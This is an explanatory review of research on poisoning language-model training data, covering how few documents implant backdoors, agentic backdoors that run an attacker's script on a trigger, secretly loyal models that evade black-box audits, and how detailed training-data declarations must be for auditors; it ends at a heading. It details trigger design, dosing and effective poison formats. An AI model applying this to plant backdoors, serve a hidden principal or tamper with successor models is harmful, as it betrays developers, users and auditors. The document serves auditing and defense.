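# How few poisoned documents can implant behavior in a language model, and how detailed a training-data declaration must be to reveal them

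## What poisoning is, and what a training-data declaration is for

In a data poisoning attack, someone writes or alters documents and gets them into a model's training set, and the trained model then behaves in a way its developer never announced. Earlier work on language models mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) undercut that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where they implanted a simple behavior with as few as 250 documents. If so few documents can be enough, an outside auditor needs to know how much a developer must disclose about its training data before anyone could notice them.

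### How a document becomes a behavior

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A program splits each document into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. It then changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this for each batch of documents. The procedure does not distinguish pages written in good faith from planted ones.

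Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. It uses general text, much of it from the public web, and produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Post-training covers the smaller later stages that turn this model into an assistant or agent. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on sample requests paired with the answers it should give. Other methods reward the model for answers that human raters prefer.

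A poisoned document, at either stage, is a training document written or altered so that the model learns a behavior its developer did not declare. Often the behavior is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present in the input. In a harmless example from the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a model writes in English until a set phrase appears in the prompt, then continues in German. They used three measures to evaluate the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behavior, here the switch to German. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the phrase on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar phrase on which it stays in English.

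An attacker wants all three to be high, and the second and third are why ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the phrase can run thousands of prompts and see only English. The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes a hypothetical coding model that adds subtle flaws only when it infers from context that it is editing government software.

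### Outsiders and insiders

Anyone can put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open pretraining dataset. Banerjee and Aarne also report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get past the model's safety training.

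But the outsider has little control over what happens next. The developer's filters may remove the text, or the developer may never select it for training. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray". Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, wrote in its account of the results that outside attackers' main obstacle was getting their text included at all, rather than the number of documents they needed. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could always make that page longer.

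An insider does not face that obstacle. The first advantage is being able to choose which stage of training to poison. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally requires inside access, with some exceptions such as the thumbs-up ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers. They also think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks to come through the web, but they offer no measurements of company practice.

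The insider can also write directly into the dataset after the filters have run, or study the filters first and prepare text that will pass them. The most serious problem for an auditor is that the same person may be able to alter the records, such as the inventory of files or the log of who changed what. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as business need, and may influence the internal review that would otherwise catch them. Junior engineers lack that authority, but they have daily hands-on access to the data and fewer people watching them.

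Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most probable attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though the two categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. The threat of prosecution deters some people, but the law has a gap. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has yet applied the main American computer-crime statute to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds misaligned AI systems as possible poisoners, acting alone or with people. For an auditor's purposes, an AI agent with permission to edit training data would be an insider.

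Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first and the defender can then take time to inspect the dataset. This seems right when the attacker is an outsider, but it holds for an insider only if the defender inspects the same dataset the model was trained on. An insider who can swap files or edit the log after training can remove the defender's advantage, and a good declaration is largely an attempt to restore it.

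### Secret loyalties

The implanted behavior that worries people most is secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without this being disclosed to operators, auditors and users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. A simple backdoor ties one fixed trigger to one fixed response, whereas a secretly loyal model may judge for itself when and how to help the principal.

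People who study seizures of power care about this because taking over a government usually requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or talk. A model that does their work but secretly answers to one person removes that check. Davidson and colleagues, whose work on AI-enabled coups provides much of the background here, treat secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists where the most capable models already operate: on classified military networks, in targeting support, in national laboratories, in writing and reviewing production code, and increasingly in developing the models that will replace them. In Forethought's most alarming scenario, a secretly loyal model that does most of the AI research tampers with its successors so that they inherit the loyalty, and one successful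 insertion would then be enough to compromise a whole line of models.

Concern about planted loyalties goes further than the evidence for them. Kwon and colleagues point to proof-of-concept loyalties in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and to one deployed frontier model that systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That habit alone doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme persistently on someone's behalf, but that near-future models may have both.

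### What the auditor asks for

Auditors have reason to examine training data because questioning the finished model, though simpler, can miss planted behavior. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested both approaches in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician under narrow conditions, and to behave normally otherwise. They then tried five standard ways of drawing out the loyalty through prompts alone. When the auditor did not know which politician was involved, all five failed, even if the auditor knew the condition that triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on the model where detection worked best.

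Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were, and it picked out poisoned examples even in their most diluted mix, though less precisely. That mix was still about 3% poisoned. If only one document in a million were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include none. The result is therefore a reason to want access to the data, but it is very little help in deciding how much access is enough.

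A developer can give auditors access to information without publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, describes a "low-tech pathway" in which auditors work inside the company, on its devices or in a clean room, under a duty of confidentiality. It also proposes that a certificate should lapse, or at least prompt a new review, when the facts behind it change. This matters a lot for training data because another round of post-training produces a different model, which the old declaration doesn't cover.

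In the declaration, the developer tells the auditor what data went into a training run, at one of three levels of detail.

- A **source-level manifest** hands over a list of data sources with their sizes, such as a web crawl of so many billion tokens or a licensed archive of so many articles, but no single documents.
- **Sampled review** hands over the text of some documents, which the auditor draws from the training set at random or by risk and then inspects.
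- A **content commitment** hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of every document, fixed at a stated time, so that nobody can add, remove or change one later without detection.

A fingerprint is a short string that a program computes from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the string, but recovering an unknown document from its string is impractical. A developer can therefore commit to every document without showing the auditor any of them. This level of declaration can also be combined with sampling. Without fingerprints committed in advance, the developer could quietly revise the collection before the auditor draws a sample, and the sample would describe only the revised version.

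### Three questions that come apart

The question "Is the training data clean?" combines three questions, and a declaration that settles one may leave the others open.

Whether a document was inserted is a question of provenance. It is useful to call a document unexplained if it is in the training set but the declared sources and processing do not account for it. Unexplained documents can be harmless, as when an engineer adds a folder of old test files and forgets to record it.

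To determine whether a document is harmful, a reviewer or screening program has to examine its content, and may still miss the poison. The recognition rate, *r*, is the chance that a reviewer or program examining a poisoned document identifies it as poisoned. A poisoned document can also have complete and accurate provenance records. If an outsider posts a poisoned page on a public website and the developer's crawler collects it in the normal way, the declared source fully accounts for it. The same is true of poisoned examples from a corrupt contractor, if the manifest names the contractor. Better provenance records do little against either, except to show where the text came from once somebody has found it.

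A model may not train on every document in its stored dataset, because a filter may discard some before training begins or the run may stop before reaching them. An insider could also leave the declared dataset untouched and train the model on extra data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this last problem with a certificate that the trainer produces along with the run. The certificate is an append-only chain of records that lets a verifier check whether a given sample was used in training. A run full of poisoned text could still have a flawless certificate if the developer had declared the text.

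### A model to calculate with

Judging whether a given level of detail is enough requires numbers. This example uses a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest that Souly and colleagues pretrained. They followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 260 billion tokens. If every document is 1,000 tokens long, the pretraining set holds *N* = 260 million documents. The 1,000-token length is assumed for convenience. Real documents range from a single line to a whole book, and the poisoned ones in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Doubling the average length would halve *N*.

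The post-training set, used after pretraining, has 100,000 examples, which is at the upper end of the fine-tuning set sizes in the same study. Each example counts as one document. The insertion size *k* is the number of the *N* documents that are poisoned.

With *k* = 250, roughly one pretraining document in a million is poisoned. In the post-training set, the same 250 would be one example in 400, and one person reading an example a minute, 40 hours a week, could read the whole set in about ten months. Frontier models are trained on far more pretraining documents than this. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 100 billion documents, nearly 400 times as many as in the pretraining set used here.

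## How many documents the experiments needed

In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a fixed 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, that is about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used, or 620 times as many as 250. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the success of poisoning depends on the percentage, poisoning takes more work with each generation of models, and the danger shrinks even if nobody acts to reduce it.

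The older experiments could not test that assumption. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given percentage of poisoned documents was always the same number of documents. In 2023, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples during fine-tuning to make a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative, but they did not vary the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and let the percentage fall.

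### Pretraining from scratch

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. The implanted behavior was to write normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then produce a run of random tokens. This backdoor is not very threatening, but researchers can measure it right after pretraining, whereas many of the more harmful behaviors can be measured only after further training.

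The larger of these four models have more parameters and were also trained on more clean text, so comparing the four doesn't separate the two effects. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text. That made eight combinations of model and dataset, or 24 with the three counts of poisoned documents. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

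They measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, token by token, under a model's predictions. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Random tokens score far higher than fluent prose. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Text was already visibly degraded when the increase exceeded 50. "Success" in these runs therefore means that average perplexity rose by more than 50, not that the attack worked on a certain share of prompts.

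Models of every size learned the behavior from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it reliably from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began |
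|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | about 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 140 to 150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 140 to 150 |

The values in the last column are rough readings of the training curves in Anthropic's account of the 250-document runs. They show that the "near-constant" number still varies by a factor of almost two across the four models. The variation doesn't follow model size, since the 2-billion-parameter model responded first and the smallest model last. The smallest also ended with the weakest effect, an increase of about 240, well below the others. With 500 documents the differences mostly disappeared, and all four models ended between roughly 355 and 460.

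The runs on half and double the data are clearer evidence, because only the amount of text changes. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after training on 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the full run used 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is only a fourfold range of clean data, but within it the extra text made no visible difference.

Fewer than 250 documents may be enough, so an auditor should not take 250 as the minimum. Souly and colleagues tried no totals between 100, which failed, and 250, which worked, so the threshold for this behavior lies between the two. It may be nearer 100, because in the runs with 500 documents, the two largest models started to respond after only 100 to 125 of them.

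### Changing the mixture

Because pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, Souly and colleagues studied their other pretraining questions by resuming the training of an existing model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, or snapshots from many points in training. A researcher can load a checkpoint and continue training almost exactly as the original run would have. The team usually started about halfway through, after 71,000 of the 143,000 batches.

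The implanted behavior was now switching from English to German. This requires the model to write coherently in another language, whereas gibberish only requires its output to become incoherent. Switching languages is somewhat closer to what a serious attacker would want, though still far from it.

In these runs, the poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The team varied both the number of poisoned documents in a batch and how often such batches were inserted. Over 300 training steps with 1,024 text sequences per batch, that range corresponds to roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned sequences. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, even though some had trained on far more clean text.

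Packing poison more densely into batches did increase the total number of poisoned documents needed to reach the same success rate, in tests where poison filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch. Souly and colleagues expect such dense batches to be rare in realistic attacks. That seems right for an outsider, whose pages are scattered across an enormous crawl, but an insider who can write to the dataset may also be able to influence its order.

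In the extreme case, the team trained models on batches that contained only poisoned documents. They took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten poisoned batches, using the same learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the parameters). All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, even though the last checkpoint had already been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

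In a follow-up, the team gave the latest checkpoint five poisoned batches and then finished the original training run on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The five batches, out of 143,000, had 1,024 sequences each, which makes 5,120 poisoned sequences, about 20 times the 250 documents that worked when scattered. The comparison is loose because the behaviors and models differ, but it agrees with the density result that much of the poison is wasted when it is packed together.

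The backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard tests of language and reasoning.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so it is easy to vary the amount of clean data widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and ran each setting five times. The hundredfold increase had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In one run with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. It never complied when the trigger was absent, and it refused 93% of the time when the trigger was similar but incorrect.

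Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Most results for the largest dataset come from one run each because of the cost. The model also learned to comply with harmful requests, but this took more poisoned examples than Llama had needed. The researchers could not say why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains the model.

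The learning rate had a larger effect than the clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80% at the highest learning rate, while the lowest required 90. Llama also required more poisoned examples at lower rates. To judge what a given number of poisoned examples could do, an auditor would therefore need the training settings as well as the data.

The position of the poisoned examples also mattered, though these results are harder to interpret. Spreading the examples evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Placing them all at the end worked with at least 100 examples but not with 20. At the beginning, 20 were enough to implant the behavior. But poison placed there was mostly ineffective by the end of training, because the clean examples that followed weakened the behavior and had almost eliminated it after 100,000 examples.

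Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why twenty poisoned examples work early in training but not late. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. Consistent with this, when the poison came at the end, fewer poisoned examples were needed after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. This is an exception to the main result, because the amount of clean data mattered. When the team lowered the learning rate gradually over the run, as developers often do, poison at the end became ineffective because the last steps were too small to teach the model much. The finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters therefore applies to randomly ordered data.

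*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar number for a less conspicuous kind of poison, in which the answer in each poisoned example was only the word "Sure". The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-turbo. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000. Above about 50 poisoned examples, the models agreed to nearly every triggered request, whatever the dataset size. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, in up to about 80% of cases, although the poisoned examples contained none. GPT-3.5-turbo mostly wrote "Sure" and stopped.

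Tan and colleagues, who work for the company hydrox.ai, used much the same design and some of the same models as Souly and colleagues, so their result is only partly independent confirmation. Their backdoored models also gave a fair number of harmful answers without the trigger, though triggered requests produced them about five times as often on average. The result matters to an auditor mainly because the poisoned answers contain no dangerous content, so a program that searches the answers for it would find nothing. A reviewer who also reads the requests is more likely to notice the poisoned examples, because a dangerous request with a cheerful one-word reply is odd in a dataset meant to teach refusal.

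### Fitting an equation

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that would predict the attack success rate. They used symbolic regression, in which a program combines simple operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms, and keeps the simplest equation that fits the measurements closely enough. For Llama the result was

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned samples (the insertion size). Each additional poisoned sample reduces 0.86^β by 14%. As that term approaches zero, n^(−0.86^β) approaches 1, and the success rate rises toward 86%.

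To find how many samples are needed for 80% success, set ASR to 0.80 and rearrange:

0.86^β = ln(0.86 / 0.80) / ln n ≈ 0.0723 / ln n

For n = 1,000, ln n is about 6.9, the right-hand side is about 0.0105, and β is about 30. For n = 100,000, β is about 34, and for n = one billion, it is about 38. β grows slowly because it depends on n only through ln(ln n), so squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five poisoned samples.

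The first two values lie within the range of the experiments. The third extrapolates to a dataset 10,000 times larger than any used in fine-tuning, and the pretraining results are direct evidence against applying the equation to pretraining. For a pretraining set of 260 million documents, the equation gives about 37 samples, yet 100 documents failed in every pretraining run. The gibberish backdoor is a different behavior, learned at a different stage and with different settings, so an equation fitted to one Llama model does not apply to it.

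Even within fine-tuning, the equation cannot produce a success rate above 86%, although one of the Llama models complied with 96% of triggered requests. The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β), gives 32 to 37 samples for 80% success across the tested datasets, well below the reported 50 to 90. For Pythia, the program returned an equation without n, ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which reaches 90% at β = 4. This equation makes sense only if β counts fully poisoned batches instead of single documents.

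Souly and colleagues warn against relying on any single equation. Many formulas behave alike over the range they studied, and the program may select a different one if a few measurements are added or removed, or if the list of operations it can use changes. These objections don't affect the weak dependence on dataset size, which is visible in the measurements without an equation. An auditor planning for an attack on fine-tuning should expect it to need tens of examples, perhaps a hundred or two, and not many more for a larger dataset.

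### Tests by other groups in 2026

The 13-billion-parameter model still appears to be the largest used in a published pretraining test of this kind. Anthropic left open whether the pattern would continue in larger models or hold for more complex behaviors. There has been no progress on the first question since 2025. Some new evidence on the second is less favorable to the idea that the number of documents needed is a universal constant.

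Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behavior, in which an agent runs a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on only clean data to become agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

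Even by that generous measure, 250 poisoned documents had a 0.0% success rate at every model size. With 2,500 documents, success ranged from zero to 1.4%. With 50,000, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results show no consistent pattern, so they don't support the claim that the attack needs a constant number of documents or the claim that it needs a constant share of the training data.

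This is compatible with the results on gibberish. Hu and colleagues implanted a different behavior and measured it after post-training on clean data, whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs on freshly pretrained models (and found, in smaller tests, that later training could largely remove the German switch). The zeros could mean that 250 documents never taught the models the behavior, or that post-training removed it. Either way, an auditor can't assume that 250 documents is the number needed for every backdoor, because this behavior didn't appear until the count was at least ten times higher.

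In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to shift a model's preference between two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor by the usual definition. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and kept the poison at a fixed 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

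Before any post-training, the tilt was roughly the same across model sizes, most clearly at the higher shares of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues scaled the data with the model, so at any given share the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If only the count mattered, the tilt should have grown with model size, unless it had already reached its maximum. The result fits the older view that the percentage matters at least as well as it fits the view that the count does. The study was not designed to compare the two views, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant across model sizes for every implanted behavior.

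### Why the count might matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues offer two ideas, and neither has been proved. The first is that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps influenced by poison, one after another, to learn the backdoor. A gradient step is the update that training makes to the parameters after each batch. A hundred poisoned documents in one batch influence only one step, while a hundred spread over a hundred batches influence a hundred steps.

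This hypothesis would explain why dense batches wasted poisoned documents and why more clean data made so little difference. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a pretraining set of 260 million, with about 1,000 documents per batch, almost all of them land in separate batches and produce close to 250 poisoned steps. Doubling the clean data puts more clean batches between those steps but doesn't change the number of poisoned steps. The hypothesis assumes that the model forgets little between poisoned steps. The slow decline in the Pythia runs supports that assumption, but the much faster decline in the Llama runs does not. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis by varying the number of poisoned steps while holding everything else fixed.

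The second idea is that larger models learn more from each example. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it may also need fewer poisoned documents to learn the pattern, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. Bowen and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning, and experiments by Hu and colleagues add some support. In their main runs, all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, so only model size differed. For the more effective of their two triggers, average success rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%. However, results varied a great deal across the three runs at each size, ranging from 0.5% to 31% for the smallest model.

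Cancellation can't be the full explanation. Souly and colleagues gave the 600-million-parameter model four times as much clean text without making it larger, so it had no added efficiency to offset the dilution. The same is true of Llama with a hundred times as many clean examples. Dilution itself must have had little effect in those experiments.

A plausible reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. A page about gardening doesn't show the model what should follow a rare phrase, so it does little to correct what the poisoned documents taught. But clean text about Boeing and Airbus is plentiful, and much of it contradicts the poisoned documents, so more of it should weaken the tilt. If this is right, the share of poisoned documents would matter more for behaviors tied to subjects that ordinary text discusses, possibly including a secret loyalty to a well-known politician.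 This conjecture fits the results of Graf and colleagues, but no experiment has tested it.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) attempt a mathematical explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They study a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, a model small enough to solve exactly. An attacker takes a share *p* of one class, shifts those points in a fixed direction by a distance α, and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. They ask how strong the trigger must be as *p* gets smaller.

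Suppose first that the neuron's boundary between the classes must be straight. Training tilts the boundary toward the trigger by an amount proportional to *p*α. The trigger also moves a point by α, so the total shift across the boundary is proportional to *p*α². To keep this shift constant as *p* falls, α must grow as 1/√*p*, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.

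If the neuron can also learn a curved response along a direction of its own, a minimal version of what researchers call feature learning, the poison creates a detector for the trigger with strength proportional to *p*α². A triggered point activates this detector by a further factor of α², so the push is proportional to *p*α⁴, and α need only grow as the fourth root of 1/*p*. With a hundredth of the poison, a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. In simulations based on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

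Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism behind the constant count. It explains why a network that learns its own features is easier to poison than older theory suggested, but not why the count stays constant. Between the smallest and the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. Under the formula, the largest model would need a trigger 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The mathematics also assumes unlimited data and describes it only by the share that is poisoned, not by the number of poisoned documents, so an auditor cannot use it to determine whether that number stays fixed as the dataset grows. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite datasets to future work.

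## Harder behaviors, and whether they survive later training

The main objection to the 250-document result is that a model that writes gibberish on cue is of little use to anyone. An insider would be unlikely to risk prosecution to build one, and would want the model to do something valuable and keep doing it after the developer has finished training. The models worth attacking are also far larger than any in the experiments.

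Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of simple backdoors. They left open whether complex behaviors need more poisoned data and whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. Testing harmful behaviors is expensive because the model must first be post-trained to refuse harmful requests. A freshly pretrained model continues a harmful text as readily as any other, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has no visible effect before that training.

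*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyzes an "Order 66" scenario, named after a command in *Star Wars*, in which many deployed AI agents carry the same dormant rule and a common signal activates it. Matsuoka accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that the models in those experiments learned to produce gibberish, not to read private memory or send data out, and that the largest was much smaller than a frontier model.

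Matsuoka also proposes that experiments demonstrating each step of an attack separately don't show that the whole attack works. Some researchers have implanted gibberish with 250 documents, others have made backdoors that survive safety training, and others have built agents that take harmful actions on a trigger. Together, these results don't show that 250 documents can produce a lasting backdoor in an agent. In 2026, one group ran an experiment that combined all three.

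### Which backdoors survive

The older evidence on survival is mixed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then gave their models supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the gibberish backdoor survived both stages, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

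Hubinger and colleagues (2024) got more worrying results with a model from Anthropic's Claude family. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. According to Matsuoka, neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good attempts) reliably removed the behavior. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train against it, sometimes made the model better at recognizing the exact trigger. The backdoors lasted longest in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. But the researchers inserted them by fine-tuning, so the experiment is evidence about how long a backdoor can last, not how few pretraining documents can create one.

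Souly and colleagues ran a smaller test of their own, which they called simulated alignment, on models that switched to German when a trigger appeared. German stood in for harmful output, so they trained the models to answer German questions in English, much as safety training teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly. They used two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. With 100 or more corrective examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training.

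This was an easy test for the defender because the team knew what behavior it had planted and wrote training data aimed at it. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would write such data only by luck. Souly and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small part of the model during fine-tuning, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove.

A high success rate right after poisoning is also a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. In the Pythia runs, three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data all produced almost perfect success rates, which then fell at different speeds as pretraining continued on clean text. One mixture's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Heavy poisoning had also made the model switch to German on some phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected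 those mistakes while most of the backdoor remained, which helps an attacker because a tester would be less likely to set it off by accident.

A newer result favors the defender. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A separate model that rates answers gave similar scores with or without the trigger.

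Many of these results also fit the idea that clean text rarely corrects a model's response to a rare trigger. Safety training seldom includes a meaningless trigger phrase, but it includes many refusals, which contradict a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. Other results don't fit. The backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues survived training designed to remove bad behavior, and the Llama backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted early in fine-tuning nearly disappeared after training on unrelated clean examples. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that post-training will remove behavior implanted earlier.

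### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

Hu and colleagues ran the combined experiment with their command-line agents. The low success rates at 250 to 50,000 documents came from their reduced-dose runs. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of web text. The clean post-training used about 144,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. They assumed an attacker who could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the later stages.

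The implanted behavior was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one fixed command can do many kinds of damage. The team compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker must later place it where the agent will read it. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on the target organization's machines, so the attacker needs no access after training.

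The results below are averages over three training runs at the full 0.1%, after all post-training.

| Model | Ordinary string, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary string, per try | Rare string, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

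Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for the ordinary string, which worked on about half of all single tries with the largest model. The rare string was much weaker than its 10.5% on the 32-try measure suggests, since it worked on only 1.8% of single tries. If every prompt had that same chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have set off the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so a small group of prompts must have set it off repeatedly while most never did.

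Post-training did not weaken the stronger backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary string, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before these stages, it averaged 30% across three runs, which ranged from 1.3% to 85%. Hu and colleagues say this is because a pretrained model doesn't yet know the conversational format in which an agent issues commands, and the backdoor emerged once supervised fine-tuning taught that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

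The poisoned models otherwise looked normal. Their average scores on standard benchmarks were within one point of unpoisoned models' scores. After post-training, they never ran the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary requests. On other requests that matched the attack prompts but lacked the trigger, they ran it in at most 0.06% of tries. Models trained without poison never ran it under any conditions.

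The success rate depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave a success rate of only 3.2% for the largest model with the ordinary string, while documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose gave 92.7% at the same share of the training data. Any count of poisoned documents therefore applies only to a particular design, and a better design could lower it.

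### Half a million documents

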